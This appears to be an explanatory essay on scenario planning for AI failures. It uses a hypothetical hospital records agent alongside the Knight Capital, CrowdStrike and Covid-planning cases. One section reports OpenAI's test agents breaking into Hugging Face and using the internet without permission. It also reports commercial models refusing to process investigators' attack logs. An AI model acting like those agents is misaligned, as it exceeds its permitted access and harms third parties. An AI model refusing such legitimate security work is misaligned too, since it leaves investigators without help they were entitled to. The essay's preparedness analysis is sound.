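# Scenario reasoning about AI failures as their speed, scale and impact grow

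## Scenarios and why they are used for AI failures

Scenario reasoning is a method of preparing for events that have not happened before. Planners describe several ways events could unfold, work out how they would need to respond to each, and fix their plans where they would fail. The method began in military planning and spread to companies and governments. People who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) now use it too, because there are few precedents for failures in the work AI systems do.

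In one invented case, a software supplier manages the patient records of 200 hospitals and uses an AI agent to tidy them. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as code, accounts and other software, with little human input between steps. The agent merges duplicate entries, moves misfiled letters and deletes files that have passed their legal retention date. Doctors open the records before they prescribe, and pharmacists check them for allergies. Then the agent starts deleting records it should keep.

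The description so far is not enough to tell how bad this failure would get. That depends on how many records the agent deletes in an hour and how many hours pass before somebody stops it. It also depends on whether the fault lies in one hospital's settings or in the agent that all 200 share, and on which records are lost. A lost record may be a duplicate that no one misses, or the only note of a patient's allergy to penicillin.

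These questions concern three dimensions of a failure. Speed is how fast a failure spreads or does harm, compared with how fast people can stop it. Scale is how many systems, organisations or people one failure reaches. Impact is how severe the harm is, how long it lasts and whether anyone can undo it. A failure can be large in scale but small in impact, or the reverse. Suppose the agent wrongly deletes one record a minute wherever the fault is active. In a day it deletes 1,440 records at one hospital, and 288,000 if the fault is active at all 200. If the supplier notices early in the morning and restores a clean backup, losing the 288,000 records may only disrupt the hospitals' work for a few hours. But losing a single allergy note could kill a patient if nobody knows it is missing.

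### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a description of one way events could unfold, written to test plans. It differs from a forecast, which is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a date.

A forecast for the records agent might be a 4 per cent chance of wrongful deletions at more than ten hospitals before the end of next year. A scenario is more like a short story. On a Friday evening the supplier installs an update that changes how the agent recognises duplicates. Overnight the agent treats patients who share a name and a birth date as one person, and deletes the shorter file. A pharmacist at one hospital notices on Saturday, rings the help desk, and reaches a contractor who has no authority to switch the agent off.

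If the supplier makes many forecasts, it can count how often they come true. It can't usefully score the scenario this way, because every added detail makes the whole story less probable, and the story will almost certainly never happen as written. The scenario is useful because it prompts the supplier to check who can switch the agent off on a Saturday. If nobody can, that is a real gap worth closing, even if the events in the scenario never happen.

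Some planners use the word "scenario" more broadly. *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes exploratory scenarios as plausible future worlds against which officials test a policy. Its example sorts these worlds by whether the UK leads or follows in innovation and whether nations are open or closed. The two usages are compatible, because how bad a failure is depends partly on the world it happens in. The Friday-night failure would be worse in a world where hospitals had let go of the staff who used to check the records by hand.

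### Deep uncertainty and the risk register

Most large organisations have a risk register, which scores each danger for likelihood and impact and lists those with the highest combined scores first. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories for companies that aim to build AI at or above human level. They strongly recommend the risk matrix, the grid on which such scores are usually plotted, because it lets a company compare dangers and set priorities. They also warn that none of these techniques will be enough for catastrophic risks from AI.

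The scores are easiest to defend where experience is plentiful. A supplier that has replaced hundreds of failed discs knows roughly how often discs fail. It has no such history for a new agent, and may face deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities, on how things work, or on the possible outcomes. The supplier's engineers may disagree about how likely a bad update is, and about whether the danger comes from how the agent reads its instructions or from the data that hospitals feed it. No one may be able to list everything that follows a deletion, because so much other hospital software reads the same records.

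*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the American research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty a little differently. It replaces the list of outcomes with disagreement about how to value them. This disagreement also occurs with AI failures. For example, a hospital might accept a week without its record system to avoid one wrong prescription, and the supplier might not. Lempert, Popper and Bankes also argue that where the evidence allows a wide range of probabilities, each party will tend to choose the ones that support the position it already holds. The supplier that sells the agent, for instance, has a reason to rate the agent's failure as unlikely.

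A risk register records a single estimate for each risk, even when experts disagree widely. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that advanced AI is hard to assess this way because experts' timelines for it differ by orders of magnitude, new capabilities can appear abruptly, and its failures are hard to foresee. The paper adds that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment, on which the public register is based, leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or below a set likelihood, and treats AI as a slow background pressure rather than a possible sudden emergency. The argument is strongest for the most advanced systems. A supplier with two years of logs from a simple records agent could defensibly estimate the likelihood of some of its errors, though probably not of a rare error that affects every hospital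 at once.

Britain's pandemic planning shows how a risk register can mislead even when its top ranking is justified. Pandemic influenza topped the public register from 2008 until COVID-19 arrived in 2020, and according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* it had topped the government's risk assessments since 2005. A 2018 briefing for a new health secretary gave the chance of an influenza pandemic in any year as 3 per cent, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century, and estimated 750,000 deaths in a "reasonable worst case".

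Officials built each entry around a single scenario of this kind, meant to be challenging yet plausible. They had two for human infectious disease, and in the 2019 assessment the influenza scenario involved 820,000 deaths. The second covered a new infectious disease other than influenza and involved 200 deaths. The health department had based it on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003. Anyone planning from those figures would conclude that only influenza could reach the scale of a pandemic. "The UK prepared for the wrong pandemic," the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry said in *Chairs statement M1* (2024).

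Mengesha and colleagues attribute the misfit to one trait of the new virus, its spread by people without symptoms. The Inquiry's account is broader and rests on far more evidence. It found that planners assumed mass illness was inevitable and prepared to cope with it, so they gave too little thought to testing, tracing and isolation, which might have slowed the spread. They also considered emergencies one at a time, so they neglected how a pandemic and the response to it could cause further crises.

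The ranking may well have been right, and the Inquiry accepts that influenza was, and remains, the greatest pandemic risk. The mistake was to use one scenario to plan for every pandemic. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu in 2010, had worried that people would read a reasonable worst case as a prediction. A row in the supplier's register that reads "agent deletes records: likelihood low, impact medium" could lead to the same mistake. It covers both a fault that one hospital reverses by noon and a fault across all 200 hospitals that nobody notices for a month, and these need different preparations.

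Katharine Hammond, who ran the responsible unit in the Cabinet Office from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that no government can plan for everything and that her staff did not have the capacity to develop several pandemic scenarios. She said the system relied instead on building capabilities and adapting them quickly. Extra scenarios do take staff time, but the Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the national assessment in 2021, recommended a range of them for each risk. It also advised that likelihood should not be the main driver of priorities, because it is so hard to assess with confidence. The Inquiry agreed with both recommendations. However, a planner who ignored likelihood altogether would have no reason to worry more about a faulty update than about an earthquake under the data centre.

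### What Kahn, Wack and RAND wanted scenarios for

Scenario planning began among people who also had few past cases to study. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the French government, RAND and the US military in the 1950s. The best-known figure at RAND was Herman Kahn, who studied war between nuclear powers, which had never happened. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (1960), he weighed the effects of such a war, from genetic damage to the long recovery, and set out the kinds of threat that might deter an attack.

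Kahn had left RAND by 1962 to co-found the Hudson Institute, according to *Herman Kahn at RAND*, a short profile from INFORMS, a society of operations researchers. The institute's *the use of scenarios* argues that scenarios can serve as artificial "case histories" where real ones are scarce, and that they force analysts to deal with details they could avoid by staying abstract. To critics who thought scenarios were divorced from reality, it replies that nobody can be certain of this when that reality has not arrived yet, and that scenarios are not meant to predict it. It counts plausibility as a virtue but warns that analysts who consider only the most plausible situations will miss much of what happens. This reasoning applies to the records agent with little change, because until an agent has emptied the records of 200 hospitals, the supplier can study only invented cases.

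Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at the oil company Shell in the 1970s, knew Kahn's approach and wanted to use it for a different purpose, to change how managers thought. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argues that forecasts are dangerous because they are often reasonably accurate. They are based on the assumption that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail when conditions change sharply, which is when a company needs them most. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts for American economic growth in 1982 was 2.1 per cent, but the economy shrank by 1.8 per cent that year.

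Shell began to experiment with scenarios in 1971 and recommended them across the group two years later. In an early attempt in France, Wack's team combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would open up the oil market, but managers learned little from the four resulting scenarios. A later set for the whole company covered a wide range of futures, and managers still could not act on it. So the planners turned to the interests of oil-producing countries. They calculated that Iran's reserves would start to shrink after about five years, which gave Iran a reason to stop expanding production and seek higher prices. This gave managers an explanation they could test against their own knowledge.

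Wack concluded that a scenario helps when it rests on sound analysis and changes what decision makers assume about the world. The supplier's managers could do little with a slide that reads "the agent might fail badly or mildly," but they could use an account of why the agent would choose the wrong file and why the help desk could not stop it.

The editors' introduction to Wack's article credits the method with preparing Shell for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. This claim concerns one company and appears alongside an account by the man who ran the work, and no one can test how Shell would have fared without him. Harvard Business Review (2013) is more cautious, saying that Shell's planners had envisioned the turmoil only "to some extent" and that the method had never really been about prediction. Other organisations have got less from it. Chermack and colleagues introduce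 a study of 24 large Australian companies that publish climate scenarios, which found that most gave little detail in their public reports on how the scenarios had informed their strategy. Another study they introduce followed NASA's Johnson Space Center, whose leaders in 2006 rejected scenarios in which commercial spaceflight mattered, though some of the ideas took hold there later.

Lempert and colleagues at RAND raised a different problem. They wanted scenarios to help people choose between actions available now, but thought ordinary scenario planning gave no systematic way to compare those actions. Three or four stories are also an arbitrary sample of possible futures. People favour stories about one dramatic event, so scenarios tend to leave out harm that builds up slowly. For the records agent, this would mean plenty of scenarios about a catastrophic Friday and none about a few wrong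 deletions a day for two years. Their solution was to have computers generate hundreds to millions of scenarios and search them for the conditions under which a plan fails, an approach known as exploratory modelling.

### From prediction to monitoring

The register relies on a way of deciding that Lempert and colleagues call "predict-then-act". The planner estimates how likely each outcome is, weights its value by that likelihood, and picks the option with the best average. They grant that this is the only logically consistent basis for decisions when its assumptions hold. Mengesha and colleagues contrast it with a "monitor-and-adapt" approach, already familiar in American defence planning and Dutch flood protection. Planners using this approach look for robust preparations, meaning ones that work acceptably in many different futures, and revise them as agreed warning signs appear. A supplier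 using predict-then-act would estimate the odds of a bad update, a hostile intruder and a misread retention rule, then spend on the one with the worst expected loss. A supplier using monitor-and-adapt would notice that a switch to freeze all deletions at all 200 hospitals helps in all three cases, and would build it before settling the odds. Such preparations cost money even if no failure comes, and the evidence that the approach suits AI is still limited. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice, and their method does not determine when to invest.

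For the records agent, the supplier and the hospitals would work roughly in this order. They first measure how fast a failure could move, how far it could reach and how much harm it could do. They then trace what one wrong deletion sets off in the systems and among the people that rely on the record, and choose scenarios that differ in important ways. They play these out with the staff who would have to respond, or compute them in large numbers. After that, they judge how likely each scenario is, and decide what to prepare and which signs would be reason to reconsider. They leave likelihood until late because testing for it early removes unlikely scenarios before anyone has examined their effects. The British assessors applied such a test by admitting a scenario to their list only if it passed a threshold of likelihood.

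## How fast a failure spreads and how fast people respond

Whether a failure counts as fast depends on how quickly people can respond. A fault that doubles its reach every week is slow for a supplier with engineers on call but fast for a committee that meets once a quarter. The speed of AI progress also matters, because a scenario describes what an AI agent could do when the scenario was written, and two years later a more capable agent may be doing the job.

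### How reach grows during a response

The simplest model assumes steady doubling. Suppose a failure starts in one place, the number of places it has reached doubles every d hours, and people take T hours to contain it. By then it has reached

N = 2^(T/d)

places, or every place there is, if that number is smaller. T is the response time. It runs from the start of the failure, whether or not anyone has noticed it, to its containment.

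The records agent's failure can keep doubling only if it can spread from one hospital to another. Suppose the copies of the agent at different hospitals share notes on which files are duplicates, and a bad note from one hospital leads the others to delete good files and write bad notes of their own. If the number of affected hospitals doubles every hour, the fault reaches 64 hospitals if the supplier takes six hours to contain it, and four if the supplier takes two. If the number doubles every 15 minutes, two hours allow eight doublings, enough to affect 256 hospitals, so the fault reaches all 200 about five minutes before the supplier contains it.

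| Response time | Hospitals reached, doubling every hour | Doubling every 30 minutes | Doubling every 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 hours | 4 | 16 | all 200 |
| 3 hours | 8 | 64 | all 200 |
| 6 hours | 64 | all 200 | all 200 |

The number of affected hospitals depends only on the ratio of T to d. Halving the response time reduces that number to its square root, so responding to the hourly fault in three hours instead of six leaves 8 affected hospitals instead of 64. To keep the fault to ten hospitals, the supplier has to respond within about 3.3 doublings, which is three hours and 20 minutes for the hourly fault and 50 minutes for the 15-minute one. It can then run a drill to see whether its staff are quick enough.

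When the number of affected sites keeps doubling, most of the damage happens late. If a failure starts at one hospital, the number of affected hospitals doubles every hour, and each loses one record a minute, they will have lost 180 records after two hours. After six hours they will have lost 3,780, just over half of them in the last hour.

Steady doubling is an assumption that can mislead in either direction. If the fault travels with an update that the supplier installs at ten hospitals an hour, it reaches 20 hospitals in two hours, more than hourly doubling would, but only 60 in six hours. If the supplier installs the update everywhere at midnight, all 200 hospitals have the fault at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a component. No response is quick enough to limit its reach, but a quick one still limits how long each hospital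 loses records. Doubling also slows before the fault reaches every hospital, because more and more of the bad notes go to hospitals that already have it.

### Where the hours go

A response has four parts: detecting the failure, diagnosing it, deciding what to do and doing it. Suppose the supplier's six hours consist of three hours before anyone notices, 90 minutes to find out what is wrong, an hour to reach a manager who can authorise a shutdown and half an hour to carry it out. The formula uses only the total, so saving an hour on reaching the manager helps as much as saving an hour on detection. It may also be much cheaper, since it requires only a rota and a phone.

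The four parts don't have to happen one after another. The supplier can freeze deletions before anyone knows why the agent is making them. If the technician on call has standing permission to do this, the response doesn't have to wait for a diagnosis or the search for a manager, and it takes three and a half hours. The failure then reaches about 11 hospitals instead of 64. The permission is easy to give because a freeze does little harm beyond letting some duplicate files pile up for a few hours. Shutting down the whole record system would be a much harder decision, because doctors would have to prescribe without seeing allergy notes.

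### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Stock markets have had automated failures of this kind for years, and regulators have studied them closely. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. Financial Planning's *Algorithm Set Off Flash Crash*, a summary of the regulators' report, describes how the fund manager Waddell & Reed scheduled an automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner of the agency that regulates American futures trading, describes widespread disruption within minutes. Traders who profit from price differences between markets had carried the shock from one market to the next. Chilton stressed that there was no single culprit. Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day, and buyers were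 already scarce when the sale began.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, then introduced circuit breakers, rules that automatically pause trading when prices move too far too fast. A pause stops the failure from spreading while people respond, but it doesn't make them respond faster.

In November 2010 the SEC also adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls that stop erroneous orders before they reach the market. According to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, broke the rule on 1 August 2012. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

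In late July Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to market. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked. That server still held code Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a later change had disabled its check for whether an order was complete. Knight had installed the new code in stages over several days, usually a sensible precaution, but the orders that could trigger the old code did not arrive until 1 August, when the New York Stock Exchange opened a new trading programme.

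At 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's internal systems began sending e-mails that pointed to the error. Staff had received 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. No automatic control connected that limit to the servers, and the monitoring screen neither displayed the limit nor raised an alarm. Technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which let further orders trigger the old code there too.

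The failure lasted about 45 minutes. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight's failure spread from one server to several more because of the mistaken fix, rather than doubling steadily as in the formula. But the case still shows how much the decision to disconnect matters. Staff saw something wrong at the opening, but left the system connected while they tried to diagnose and repair it. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited the damage to around $50 million. This figure is rough because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions.

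Circuit breakers could not have replaced that guidance, because they respond to prices and so catch a fault only after it has moved a price a long way. The SEC pointed to a simpler control that Knight lacked, which was to compare the orders leaving its system with the orders entering it. The equivalent for the records agent would compare the number of files it deletes with the number that have passed their retention date.

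Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not ask whether any of its other systems could send erroneous orders. A scenario about any system that trades on wrong information, rather than only about leftover test data, would have covered both failures.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

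A more recent case unfolded over days. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got in on Saturday 11 July and gained wider access the next day. Hugging Face detected the intrusion the following week and made it public on 16 July, still without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. Its investigators connected the agents to the intrusion on 20 July, and the company said so publicly the next day.

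It also took time to establish how many agents were involved. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face over six days. Earlier accounts had suggested that one or two agents were involved.

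The two companies responded to the same failure at different speeds. Hugging Face had already stopped the agents on its own systems when the security teams made contact, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement. But the agents kept breaking into OpenAI's internal network until 19 July, eight days after they entered Hugging Face. A hospital that cuts off the records agent would likewise protect only its own records, and the other 199 hospitals would keep losing theirs until the supplier acted.

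Eight days may also be too short a count. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what the agents had been doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs. Counted from late May, detection took more than seven weeks. OpenAI and Knight both had evidence of the fault well before the damage, but the people who could have prevented the damage did not act on it. A planner who assumes five-minute detection in a scenario should therefore check who receives the alarm and what that person is allowed to do about it.

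### What automation can shorten

Automation helps most easily with detection. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's use of AI to sort real alarms from the daily noise with flagging the intrusion. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages staff within minutes on any day of the week. The main risk is false alarms. If software checks the records agent once an hour at each of 200 hospitals, it makes 4,800 checks a day, and an error rate of one in a thousand would produce about five false alarms daily. Staff might soon give them as little attention as Knight's staff gave the e-mails.

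Diagnosis can get faster too. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, and estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The company's estimate was not tested against human analysts. The commercial AI models it tried first unexpectedly refused to process the attack records, because their safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to an openly available model on its own computers, and now advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one.

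To automate a decision, people have to make it in advance. The supplier could set a rule that freezes all deletions when the agent removes more than twice the usual number of files in an hour. If the threshold is too low, the freeze will interrupt hospitals clearing out old files for good reasons. An agent that wrongly deletes a few files a day will never trigger the freeze if the threshold is high.

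Computers can also carry out a wrong action in seconds. Knight's technicians made the failure worse by hand, and software with the same mistaken diagnosis would have done so sooner. The safest actions to automate are therefore those that stop something and that people can easily reverse, such as freezing deletions. Restoring lost records is riskier, because a faulty restore could overwrite notes that doctors have made since. OpenAI concluded from what happened in July that safeguards have to work at the speed of the agents. For the records agent, that is a good reason to automate the freeze, but a weaker reason to automate repairs.

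### How quickly a scenario goes out of date

AI progress is slower than any of these failures, but it can still outpace the people who write scenarios. A common measure of progress is the 50 per cent time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR measures length by the time a human expert would need, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

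*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days using a new set of tasks and 109 days using the old set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months.

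The length of task an agent can handle grows by doubling, as a spreading fault does. If it doubles every four months, an 18-month-old scenario assumes tasks that are too short by a factor of about 23. The factor is about 6 if the doubling takes seven months and about 70 if it takes 89 days. Suppose the supplier wrote its scenario for an agent that does ten minutes' worth of a clerk's work between human checks, or 20 records at two records a minute. At the four-month rate, an agent 18 months later could do nearly four hours' worth, or about 450 records. A supplier that let the agent do that much between checks would have far more deletions to undo by the time a person looked.

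These factors are uncertain partly because the best models now exceed what the test can measure well. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* notes that METR cautions that measurements around 16 hours are noisy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. The ends of that range are almost four doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

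*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that the models do worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

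Progress may also be speeding up. Earlier that month, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. If the estimate is right, a doubling time based on earlier years understates how outdated old scenarios are.

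Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes a good case that these gains reach real work more slowly, drawing on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from ordinary jobs. Software can score every task, no task involves other agents, and very few carry a penalty for mistakes. Tidying patient records differs on that last point, since one wrong deletion can matter a great deal.

Company data also suggest that agents can reliably complete only much shorter tasks at work than METR's chart indicates. According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible assignments. On METR's chart, agents had already reached the same success rate on four-hour tasks in early 2026. Naam argues that the gap is growing.

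The size of the gap depends on how much reliability the work needs. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's figures for October 2026. Its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent. The agents therefore complete long tasks fairly often, but they are not very dependable even on the shorter ones. A hospital should not let an agent with either success rate delete files unsupervised. But that precaution does little to protect the hospital if its supplier lets one do so anyway, and the scenario concerns this kind of unreliable agent working on a long task.

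In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend distinguishing between what AI systems can do, where organisations use them, and how society changes as a result. They also warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if the most powerful systems arrive in the late 2020s. The supplier may well keep the same model in its records agent for 18 months, during which an old scenario about the agent stays roughly accurate. When the supplier replaces the model, the hospitals get 18 months of progress overnight.

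## How shared models and dependencies enlarge a failure

A fault in the records agent can reach many hospitals in two ways. In a common-cause failure, the hospitals fail together because they share a component, such as the AI model that decides which files are duplicates. In a cascade, a failure in one system causes failures in systems that depend on it, as when one hospital's agent passes a bad note to another's. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares AI incidents to fires. Some start small and spread, like an untended campfire in a dry forest, and others cover a wide area almost at once, like a burning factory. The supplier needs to know which kind of failure it faces, because cutting the links between hospitals would stop a cascade but would not fix a fault that every hospital already has.

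### Two hundred hospitals with one fault

Suppose each of 200 hospitals has a 0.1 per cent chance of a failure on a given day. On average, there is then one failure every five days. If the failures are independent, meaning that one hospital's failure doesn't make another's more likely, 82 per cent of days pass without any failure. Ten or more hospitals would fail on the same day about once in 150 billion years.

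Now suppose all 200 hospitals run one model, and every failure comes from a single fault in it. The average is still 0.2 hospitals a day, but no hospital fails on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 200 fail on the remaining day. A supplier that records only the average in its risk register would treat the two cases as equal, even though the second takes much longer to repair. Five engineers who can each restore two hospitals a day would easily keep up with one failure every five days, but would need 20 days to restore all 200.

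Most real systems fall between these extremes. Engineers usually describe them with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from events disabling the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) traces the method to Fleming and describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems. It splits each component's failure rate λ in two:

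λ = λ_ind + λ_ccf, and β = λ_ccf / λ

Here λ_ind is the rate of failures that affect one component alone, and λ_ccf is the rate of common-cause events. With a beta factor of 5 per cent, a hospital's 0.1 per cent daily chance of failure consists of a 0.095 per cent chance of a fault of its own and a 0.005 per cent chance of a fault that hits all 200 hospitals.

| Beta factor | Separate failures per year, all hospitals | Average time between failures of all 200 |
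|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | no common-cause failures |
| 1% | 72 | 274 years |
| 5% | 69 | 55 years |
| 10% | 66 | 27 years |
| 50% | 37 | 5.5 years |
| 100% | 0 | 2.7 years |

With a beta factor of 1 per cent, a simultaneous failure at all 200 hospitals is about 500 million times more likely than one at ten would be if the hospitals failed independently. The supplier could hardly detect this in its logs, because even a beta factor of 5 per cent lowers the number of separate failures only from 73 a year to 69, and the number varies by more than that from year to year by chance.

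Beta factors are typically about 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed backup equipment, and higher where components share their design, environment or maintenance. The 200 copies of the records agent share their design and maintenance, so the supplier has little reason to assume a low value.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers at the same time, crashing those that installed it. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions detected at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34 per cent. The researchers could measure this because they were already scanning hospital systems over the internet every few hours to watch for ransomware. The connections through which hospitals exchange patient records had about six outages a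 day in the previous two weeks and 128 on the day of the update.

Of the 1,098 services that went down, the researchers classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including access to scans and fetal monitoring. More than half were unrelated to care or could not be identified. The outages are only indirect evidence of disrupted care, since staff may have had another way to see the records, and the study did not measure harm to patients. Staff had to repair each affected computer by hand, and hospitals recovered unevenly from the single fault. Most of the services that were timed were back within six hours, but about 8 per cent took more than two days.

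The outage had one cause, but two-thirds of the hospitals showed no disruption. The update affected only computers that ran both CrowdStrike's software and certain versions of Windows. A beta factor cannot describe this, because it assumes that a common cause disables everything. Engineers can instead use the alpha-factor model, which gives the share of failures that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. These shares are hard to estimate because, as *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) explains, engineers generally know a lot about how often components fail but very little about how often they fail together. For 200 hospitals, the supplier would need 200 shares, and it may never have seen a common-cause failure.

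### Whether different models make different mistakes

The hospitals might try to lower their beta factor by using agents built on different models. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture when many organisations rely on the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation and still make society worse off, because the organisations' mistakes coincide.

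Switching models helps only if the new model makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. If each hospital picks the best model it can find, the hospitals may end up with models that make similar mistakes.

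Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent judgement a group of models contains. Nine models from seven families judged how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs related to each other, for example whether one followed from the other. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the models' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent voters:

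n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With k = 9 models and a correlation of ρ = 0.39 between their errors, the effective number of independent models, n, is about 2.2. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise n above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about one time in 11. A hospital should therefore be cautious about letting an agent delete a file just because several models approve.

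*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) converts a result of this size, nine models that together provide two independent votes, into a beta factor of about 46 per cent. IEC 61508 expects 0.5 to 5 per cent for electronic systems of deliberately different design. The 46 per cent figure assumes that each model misses one fault in ten, and it is the highest value consistent with the data. It is therefore best read as a warning that using different brands of model may give much less protection than using different electronics.

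Models' errors were also correlated on other tasks, though to varying degrees. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) found a lower error correlation of 0.285 among seven models, making them equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 among the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. On legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. All these tests used questions with known answers, and none involved agents that manage files.

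Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, objects that any such measurement depends on which models and questions a researcher includes, and on what the researcher counts as independence. Two models may make the same mistake because they have the same flaw, or because the question is hard. Kohli tried to separate these causes by using human disagreement as a measure of difficulty, and found that it explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the panel's shortfall on the main set of questions. But a question that people find easy can still be hard for every model. The distinction matters less to a patient whose file several models would have deleted than to the supplier choosing a remedy, since a different model may help with a flaw but not with an ambiguous record.

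### How one failure causes others

A cascade depends largely on R, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. The first failure causes R more, those cause R² between them, and so on. When R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 20 when R is 0.95. When R is 1 or more, the total has no limit. In practice, the cascade then stops only if it dies out by luck, somebody intervenes, or it runs out of systems to reach. The examples in the previous section that double steadily are cascades of this kind.

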